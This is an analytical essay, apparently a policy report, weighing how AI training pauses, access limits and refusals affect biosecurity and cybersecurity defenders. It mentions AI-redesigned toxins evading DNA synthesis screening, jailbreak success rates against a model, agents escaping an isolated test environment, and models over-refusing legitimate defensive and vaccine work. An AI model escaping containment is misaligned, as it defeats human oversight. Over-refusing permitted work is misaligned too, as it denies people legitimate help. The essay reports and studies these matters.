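Someone who designs a protein or a virus on a computer still needs physical DNA to make it, and many laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a key choke point. Screening software compares each order with the genes of known toxins and pathogens, and staff can then question the customer about a match. Screening matters partly because a model's refusals cannot reliably replace it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a test in which a model's tendency to refuse was a poor guide to how dangerous the protein sequences it produced might be.

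AI design tools exposed a weakness in this method. They can change much of a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function, and the gene for the new version may no longer resemble anything on the list. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used AI to rewrite the genetic code for a known toxin. They sent the results to four DNA companies, and nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

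Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that thousands of AI-made variants got past screening in a larger study. A team from several companies and institutions then wrote and deployed better algorithms. Horvitz says in *The Paraphrase Project* that the updated software can flag dangerous proteins even after someone has altered their sequences in this way. The update restored much, but not all, of the detection.

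The defenders in this case didn't need a stronger model than the attackers'. They found the weakness with the kind of protein-design tools that attackers could also use, and they fixed most of it with a software update, but they did need to know about it early. The full study appeared in October 2025, two years after the first test, and the White House official then in charge of biosecurity had advised the researchers not to distribute their first paper. The companies got a head start because the researchers kept quiet, and they would have lost it if anyone else had tried the same experiment.

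A better model may matter more for predicting which entirely new proteins could be dangerous. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre about the study thinks this will be the significant challenge. A list of known genes is little help here, so the software would have to work out what a protein does from its sequence. A specialised model that did this better than anything publicly available could give screeners a lead over attackers. Attackers would face a hard problem too, because designing a harmful protein from scratch is much more difficult than disguising a known one.

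For now, screening more orders would probably help more than screening them more accurately. Suppose companies that handle 90% of orders screen them and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. If dangerous orders are spread evenly across companies, 14.5% get through. A better detector that catches 99% would cut that to 10.9%, while requiring every company to use the existing detector would cut it to 5%. The difference is larger if attackers look for companies that don't screen. NTI describes a recent US bill as the first serious bipartisan attempt to make screening compulsory.

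Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, a co-author of the study who works for a DNA company, notes that a 2023 US executive order encouraged equipment makers to check their customers too. He wants several layers of control, so that if an order gets past one, the next may stop it.

### Noticing an outbreak early

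If a dangerous pathogen starts to spread, defenders gain time by detecting it early. Doctors report unusual cases, and some health agencies test wastewater or travellers' nasal swabs. The broadest method, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can pick up a virus that nobody was looking for. Software then searches the results for sequences that are unfamiliar, dangerous or becoming more common from week to week.

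AI can help with that search, for example by recognising a heavily altered virus as a relative of a known one. Models trained on genetic sequences probably suit the job better than general-purpose models, which could still help a small team write its software or read foreign news reports. Neither kind needs to be better than the attacker's model, because the aim is to spot a spreading infection, whatever its origin.

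A simple calculation suggests that processing samples faster can speed up detection as much as making monitoring more sensitive. Suppose infections double every three days, and a monitoring programme detects the virus once one person in 1,000 has caught it. A programme ten times as sensitive would detect it at one person in 10,000, about ten days earlier. Cutting the time from sample to result from 14 days to four would also save ten days, and would require couriers, sequencing machines and staff.

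An early warning also helps only if someone acts on it. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans news and online reports, issued an alert about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 30 December 2019. Chinese authorities confirmed that the virus was spreading between people on 20 January and closed off the city on 23 January. A more capable system might have issued the alert a few days earlier, but the confirmation came three weeks after the alert.

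### What protein-design models have achieved

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body or on a virus. Designing binders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, is therefore a useful early step towards a treatment. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, had designed binders for five human proteins. The company Onava made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets.

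Success varied widely between targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 18 of the 35 binders were for one target and only one was for another. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but a specialised model chose the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and two others picked which candidates were worth making.

Specialised models may still do better on their own. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a success rate of 19% from the original RFdiffusion paper. OpenAI's and RFdiffusion's results come from separate experiments, so they are only loosely comparable. In a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% from RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. General models are still far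 behind at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 and the specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93.

A defender without access to frontier AI would lose little in this kind of work today. The research organisation Biohub, which released ESMFold2 openly in May 2026, says researchers used it to design binders for five targets, and that the computer search took days instead of months. If general models keep improving at their current rate, they could overtake such specialised tools, and a frontier model might then give defenders an advantage it doesn't give them now.

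OpenAI had more success when it asked its models to revise existing proteins. In one experiment, 128 of 182 redesigned antibody fragments (70%) still attached to their target, and in another 179 of 272 (66%) did. A model that could update an antibody within days could help during a pandemic, when viruses change and old treatments stop working. For example, US regulators authorised an antibody from Eli Lilly against COVID-19 in November 2020, then withdrew permission to use it alone the following April because new variants resisted it. But OpenAI published no figures on potency or toxicity, and a protein that attaches to its target may still do nothing useful, or do harm.

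For some researchers, models' refusals to answer may be a bigger obstacle than their limited capability. One of SecureBio's tests covers laboratory work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. People developing a vaccine against one of those pathogens might need answers to similar questions.

### From a design to an injection

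Design can take up very little of a vaccine's timetable, as it did for COVID-19. The table combines milestones from the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines, which use the same mRNA technology.

| Date in 2020 | Milestone | Days since the sequence became public |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna settles on its vaccine's design | 2 |
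| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July | Both vaccines enter large trials | 198 |
| 2 December | The UK authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December | The first patient outside a trial receives it | 332 |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 326 days before authorisation. A model that designed it instantly would have brought authorisation forward from 2 December to 30 November.

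Much of the remaining time went on trials, which depend on people as well as paperwork. To show that a vaccine works, researchers have to wait until enough participants fall ill to compare those who got it with those who got a placebo. If a trial needs 160 cases in a placebo group of 20,000 people, and 0.5% of the group falls ill each month, the wait is 1.6 months. Doubling the number of volunteers halves the wait, but a better AI model shortens it only if it helps researchers pick places where the disease is about to surge. AI could also speed up the paperwork and look for problems in manufacturing data, but existing general models can probably do much of this already.

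Manufacturing and delivery take even longer. Operation Warp Speed saved months by paying companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Even so, at the end of 2021, a year after the first injections, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

In 2021, under the UK's presidency of the G7, governments, scientists and drug companies launched the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For a vaccine, that means being authorised and ready for large-scale production, so most people would be vaccinated well after day 100. COVID-19 vaccines would have had to arrive 226 days sooner to meet this goal, and faster design could have saved at most two of those days. The mission's supporters hope to save most of the rest by preparing before an outbreak, with prototype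 vaccines for each family of viruses likely to cause a pandemic, networks of hospitals ready to start trials, and factories that can switch products quickly.

Scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines quickly in 2020 because they had spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew which part of the virus to target. Some viruses are harder, and researchers have been trying to make an HIV vaccine since the 1980s. Better protein models could help most with these harder viruses and with building the prototypes. In June 2022, South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine whose main component scientists had designed on a computer, so the approach can produce a working vaccine, though this one came 18 months after the first mRNA injections.

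Defenders would do this work over years, before an outbreak. A model six months ahead of the attackers' would speed up some of it but wouldn't replace a missing factory. If model progress stopped, defenders would lose the improvements that later models might have brought to the hard cases, and that loss could matter a great deal over a decade.

### Masks, filters and germicidal light

Amodei's claim that biology favours attackers relies on vaccines being slow. Physical protection doesn't have to wait for a vaccine, or even for anyone to identify the pathogen. An N95 mask must filter out at least 95% of very fine test particles, whatever the particles contain. More particles leak in around the edge than pass through the filter, so US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted N95 cuts what the wearer breathes in to a tenth, and that a full-face respirator cuts it to a fiftieth.

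Cleaner air protects everyone in a room, including people who aren't wearing a mask. If an infected person gives off *E* virus particles an hour in a room of volume *V*, the concentration in the air settles at about

*C* = *E* / (*kV*)

where *k* is the number of times an hour that ventilation, filters or lamps clean a volume of air equal to the room's. Raising *k* from 2 to 12 cuts the concentration to a sixth. Some of that cleaning can come from far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, inactivates microbes but barely penetrates skin. The lamps produce a little ozone, so rooms that use them still need ventilation, and scientists are still studying the effects of long exposure.

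These measures could slow a virus enough for a vaccine to arrive in time. Imagine a virus that each infected person passes to three others, with five days between rounds of infection. Suppose half of all infections happen in buildings that get the better air, and that infections there fall to a sixth along with the concentration. Each person then infects 1.75 others on average instead of three. Starting from 1,000 infections, the unchecked virus would run through most of the world's population within 100 days. With the cleaner air, the round of infections at day 100 would number about 73 million. If masks lowered the average further, to 1.2, that round would number about 38,000. A vaccine that met the 100-day goal would come too late against the unchecked virus, but could still prevent most of the harm if both cleaner air and masks had slowed the spread.

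None of this needs a frontier model, and it works about equally well whichever model the attacker uses. For airborne viruses, then, the asymmetry that Anthropic's Amodei describes comes more from a lack of preparation than from biology. He is right about any defence that people start only after an attack. In early 2020, hospitals in many countries ran short of masks, and nurses reused single-use ones. Fitting filters or lamps in millions of buildings would also take years.

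Physical protection has other limits. People eat together, share homes and get tired of masks, so actual reductions would be smaller than those in a workplace rule. Masks and air filters do little against diseases that spread through food, water or insects. Somebody also has to pay for equipment that may sit unused for decades. If a reusable respirator costs $30, buying one for each of 10 million essential workers would cost $300 million, before training and replacement filters.

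Early access to a better model could still give governments the kind of warning Toner wants them to use. Four to seven months is enough time to order respirators, but probably too little to refit a country's schools. A respirator that a hospital buys this year would protect a nurse just as well against a virus designed later with a much better model, as long as the respirator still fits and the hospital has kept spare filters.

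## What each form of restraint would take from defenders

If AI companies stopped training new models, nurses would still have respirators and hospitals could still install security patches. Defenders would also keep every model they already use. A supporter of a pause makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, where the pause would stop training but let people keep running existing models.

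Limits on release and access can suddenly take away tools that defenders already have, while a training halt only prevents them from getting future ones. How much this matters depends on whether the halt covers one laboratory, one country's laboratories, or every developer in the world.

### The lead in months

Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the closed frontier, which is within the range of recent estimates. If only the closed developers stop training and open-weight models keep their pace, the defenders' lead halves in three months and disappears in six. If open-weight models slow to half that pace because they have no leader to copy, the lead halves in six months and disappears in 12. If everyone stops, the lead stays at six months. The table also shows how long two kinds of defence would keep working, one that needs no lead and one that needs a three-month lead.

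| Who stops training | Lead after 3, 6 and 12 months | A defence that needs no lead works for | A defence that needs 3 months works for | Free models after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6, 6, 6 | No limit | No limit | 6 months past today's frontier |
| Closed developers; free models keep their pace | 3, 0, none | 6 months, then only by using free models | 3 months | 6 months past today's frontier |
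| Closed developers; free models slow to half pace | 4.5, 3, 0 | 12 months, then only by using free models | 6 months | Level with today's frontier |
| Everyone | 6, 6, 6 | No limit | No limit | 6 months short of today's frontier |

Defenders' lead is the same whether everyone stops or nobody does, but attackers are much weaker if everyone stops. After a year-long halt, their open-weight models would be 12 months less advanced than without it. By AISI's February estimate of how fast models' hacking skills are growing, those models could handle security tasks only about a sixth as long as they otherwise could. A clinic that hasn't changed its systems in years would benefit most, because it makes no use of defenders' lead and is exposed to whatever attackers can do. A browser maker that adopts each new model immediately might notice little difference.

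If only closed developers stop and open-weight models keep advancing at full pace, the halt sets back defenders but not attackers, as opponents of frontier restraint argue. If open-weight models advance at half pace, then after a year attackers are six months of progress behind where they would have been without the halt, and defenders are 12 months behind. If open-weight models slowed down only after catching up with closed ones, the halt would set defenders back first and attackers later.

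### One laboratory stops

OpenAI tried a small version of this in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research." It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra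 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

Defenders had to wait longer for Astra, which in Irregular's later tests solved more than twice as many of the hard challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which the company was reporting to the software's maintainers. A wait of several weeks can delay such discoveries by just as long.

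But defenders could use other companies' models in the meantime. Anthropic had just said that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When one laboratory pauses, defenders lose only its models' lead over the next best ones they can use. If the leader is six months ahead of open-weight models and its nearest rival is five months ahead, the leader's pause shortens defenders' lead by at most a month, provided the rival keeps its pace.

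The pause didn't affect attackers who use free models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights that same month. Anthropic had warned in June that a slowdown by one party could reduce safety if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). It was calling at the time for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage.

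Counting months of lead also leaves out OpenAI's main reason for pausing, which was to prevent its own models from causing harm. Another incident like the Hugging Face break-in would have given defenders more work and might have delayed OpenAI longer than the pause did. Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought points out that forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release have set the company back by weeks to months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), he suggests that a steadier pace might therefore be no slower overall.

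### One country's laboratories stop

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would stop much of the work at American laboratories. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill. Their summary mentions no exemption for defensive models.

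According to the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks." The word "unauthorized" might allow for testers who have permission, but they need the same skills as criminals, so removing those skills from a model would also deprive testers of them. The definition of superintelligence also includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might decide that some models already on sale meet this definition. Since the ban covers deployment as well as development, defenders could then lose models they already use.

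A halt in the US alone would stop most development of closed frontier models, but Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, could continue. The bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but those might take years to work, if they worked at all. Until then, the lead would shrink as it does in the middle rows of the table. If a Chinese company took the lead, it would decide who got early access to its models, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and an American hospital couldn't count on being included.

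Some supporters of a US halt have plans in case China refuses to join. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China." Lifland is mainly concerned with keeping superintelligence under control. But that pace would leave the US with little or no lead, so the plan would probably sacrifice any defence that needs a three-month lead.

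### Every developer stops

If the companies that publish weights stop too, defenders keep their lead and attackers' free models stop improving. Defenders lose what later models would have brought, such as more reliable agents and help designing the most difficult vaccines. In return they get time, which open-source maintainers, for example, could use to work through their backlog of reported flaws without a stronger model adding to it.

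Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, thinks people have barely begun to learn what existing models can do. He told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that people would still be getting better at using them after a ten-year halt. He also acknowledged that stronger models would do more things better, and probably more cheaply. Attackers, who already have open-weight models, would also keep learning during a halt.

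The lead would last only as long as everyone kept to the halt. A government or a well-funded gang could secretly train an existing open-weight model further, as Z.ai did openly to make GLM-5.3. If such work improved attackers' models at a tenth of today's pace, a six-month lead would shrink to three months in two and a half years and disappear in five. It would disappear much sooner if the halt did not cover the publishers of open-weight models.

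Irving believes that fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders, could slow development if they agreed. This may be true of the frontier, but to protect the hospital, the agreement would also have to bind the companies that publish weights and any company that might take their place.

### Training continues but few people get the models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and access returned the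 next day.

Defenders went without the models for 19 days. The order immediately forced them back to the next-best model, though Anthropic could still train new ones. If the withdrawn models were six months ahead of open-weight models and the next best was four months ahead, defenders lost two months of lead on the first day. If Anthropic had stopped training for those 19 days instead, the lead would have shrunk by 19 days at most.

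Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter against the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes the letter as saying the government had "taken the best models away from defenders." Stamos said the White House seemed alarmed that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, which demonstrates how a flaw works. Attackers can use it to plan a break-in, and security teams to work out what to protect. He said only the Mythos models, which Anthropic had given to vetted Glasswing partners, could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

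The letter added that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could also write proofs of concept. If so, the order did little to stop attackers, but defenders who needed a proof of concept could use those models too. Fable 5 had also been available to most defenders for less than a week. The Glasswing partners probably lost more because, according to Stamos, no other company's model could do what Mythos 5 did. Axios mentions no break-in or late patch that the signatories blamed on the order.

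Over 100 people eventually signed, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told the magazine that the order created a "massive imbalance" because attackers don't obey policy. He also advised people to assume that attackers already had frontier models, or older ones almost as powerful. If attackers had only the older ones, a defender who switched to a similar model would have been roughly evenly matched with them.

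Trusted access reduces the loss for defenders who qualify, and the earlier they are admitted, the more it helps. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it planned to offer the most advanced security functions to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. If open-weight models match a new closed model after six months, a partner who gets the closed model on the first day has six months to use it before attackers catch up, while a hospital that has to wait four months has only two.

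*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) supports limited-release programmes but says they delay the benefits of new models, make it harder for outsiders to check companies' claims about those models, and divide organisations into those with access and those without. It recommends that governments use the head start for a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed. Its managers would first decide whom to help, perhaps starting with security companies that serve many customers, or water and power suppliers whose failure would do the most harm.

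The programme would then turn the models into tools for those organisations and send engineers to help install them. Ee and Kraprayoon mention a US health agency's project, UPGRADE, which is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch security flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building digital copies of whole hospitals for testing. The programme would probably help the two IT staff more than a place among the Glasswing partners would, and it could continue during a training halt.

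Wider access also gives criminals like the young man in Addis Ababa more accounts to steal. But GLM-5.3 arrived soon after Mythos Preview, which suggests that limiting access to a short list of users doesn't keep the capability from attackers for long.

### The model is on sale but refuses security work

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it announced that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would go to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026). Debugging is part of repairing security flaws, so some defenders regained access to Fable 5 but not its full help with those repairs.

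If frontier models refuse a defensive task and the best model that will do it is open-weight, as happened to Hugging Face, the defender's lead over attackers on that task can fall from six months to zero on the first day. A defence that needs a three-month lead then fails at once, though one that needs no lead can continue.

Refusals by closed models affect attackers who use those models, but not attackers who use open-weight ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every rewording had the remaining 8.5% chance of working, independent of the others, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations and is stricter with accounts it considers risky, so a persistent attacker might lose the account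 first.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to security. It expected more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. Daybreak Blue would spare vetted defenders some of this friction, so small organisations that haven't applied would probably face most of it.

### More computing power for existing models

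Defenders who can't get better models could run more copies of the ones they have. Parrack wants the US to keep AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power companies use for it, while companies continue to deploy AI. He argues that the US's lead of a few months in research matters less than its advantage in AI computing power, which he puts at about nine times China's. Epoch AI's figures imply about seven times. Parrack writes that even with models no better than China's, the US could put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

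A limit on training might free some of this computing power for defenders. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for research and 40% to serve customers. If it moved half of its research chips to serving customers, it could serve 75% more customers. Some of the extra computing power would go to safeguards, since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The rest could lower prices for the hospital group with 400 systems to search.

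But Parrack is writing about rival states. A large national total does little for a hospital that can't afford its share, and a criminal gang doesn't have to outspend a country, because a working attack on Firefox costs about $1,000.

Running more copies also helps only if someone can act on what the copies find. The extra computing power would therefore be most useful for work that needs little human attention, such as reading every security alert over a weekend.

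### Exempting defensive models

A law that stopped frontier training could still exempt models trained for defence. Critics can reasonably call this a loophole, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill as exploiting it, as Z.ai found when it trained GLM-5.3. A developer that wanted to keep building stronger models could describe them all as defensive.

This objection is strong for models that find flaws and weaker for some other tools. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that developers train models on skills that favour defence, such as writing patches, keeping track of an organisation's software, connecting security alerts and responding to incidents. But a model that understands a patch well enough to test it could also help an attacker work out what the patch repairs. In biology, a model that predicts which proteins are dangerous could help DNA companies screen orders, but someone could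 also use it to choose the most harmful of a thousand designs.

Lawmakers could base the exemption on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer labels it. For example, a developer could continue training as long as private tests run by a body such as AISI or CAISI showed that the model was no better at building exploits than today's best. If the score rose unexpectedly, as GLM-5.3's did, training would have to stop. A cap on the size of the training run would make it harder to build a new general model under the exemption, and a ban on publishing the weights would keep attackers from downloading the model. The testers would need harder tests than ExploitBench, on which Astra already has a perfect score.

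Such a rule would forbid the attacking agents that Zhuo and colleagues want developers to build. Lawmakers could license a few isolated sites for these agents, but the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped was also supposed to be isolated.

An exemption is easier for a single company to manage than for a regulator. During its August pause, OpenAI moved paused projects to more secure systems, giving priority to safety and alignment work. It knew what each project was for and could stop it if the results looked dangerous. A regulator would know much less about the projects it had to judge, and the companies running them would have reasons to exaggerate the projects' defensive value.

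### A pause with conditions

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that one company could start and later reverse. The company would stop frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments meant to increase capability. It would define the pause to suit its teams, and move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If others didn't follow its example, it would resume training.

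The company's option to resume training limits what defenders can lose. Suppose it is the only company at the frontier and has a six-month lead over open-weight models, which keep improving at the same rate. If it resumes after two months, it still has a four-month lead, so a defence that needs a three-month lead would work throughout the pause. If rivals at the frontier kept training, defenders could use their models and would lose even less. Meanwhile, the staff who moved to product work could build some of the defensive tools that Saxe says vendors don't yet sell.

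If the company resumed at its old speed, its lead would stay at four months and it would not regain the two it lost. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory, with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, might do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. At that relative speed, it could regain the lost time in a little over two months. But followers can also copy the leaders, so defenders shouldn't rely on a quick recovery.

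It may also be hard to tell whether other companies have paused. Irving acknowledges that a conditional promise requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which they tend not to do. It would help if the company set a fixed deadline, announcing that it would resume after two months unless its main rivals and the leading publishers of open-weight models had also stopped. Defenders would then know in advance the most they could lose.

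In the interview with Reed, Irving also describes temporary pauses just before a company trains an especially dangerous model. He suggests pausing for at least a few months and moving people and computing power from capability to safety. Unless publishers of open-weight models also paused, a defence with a three-month margin could withstand a pause of at most three months. Irving notes that any government can work on cyber and biological defences without waiting for others to agree. Making each defence less dependent on a lead would allow a longer pause.
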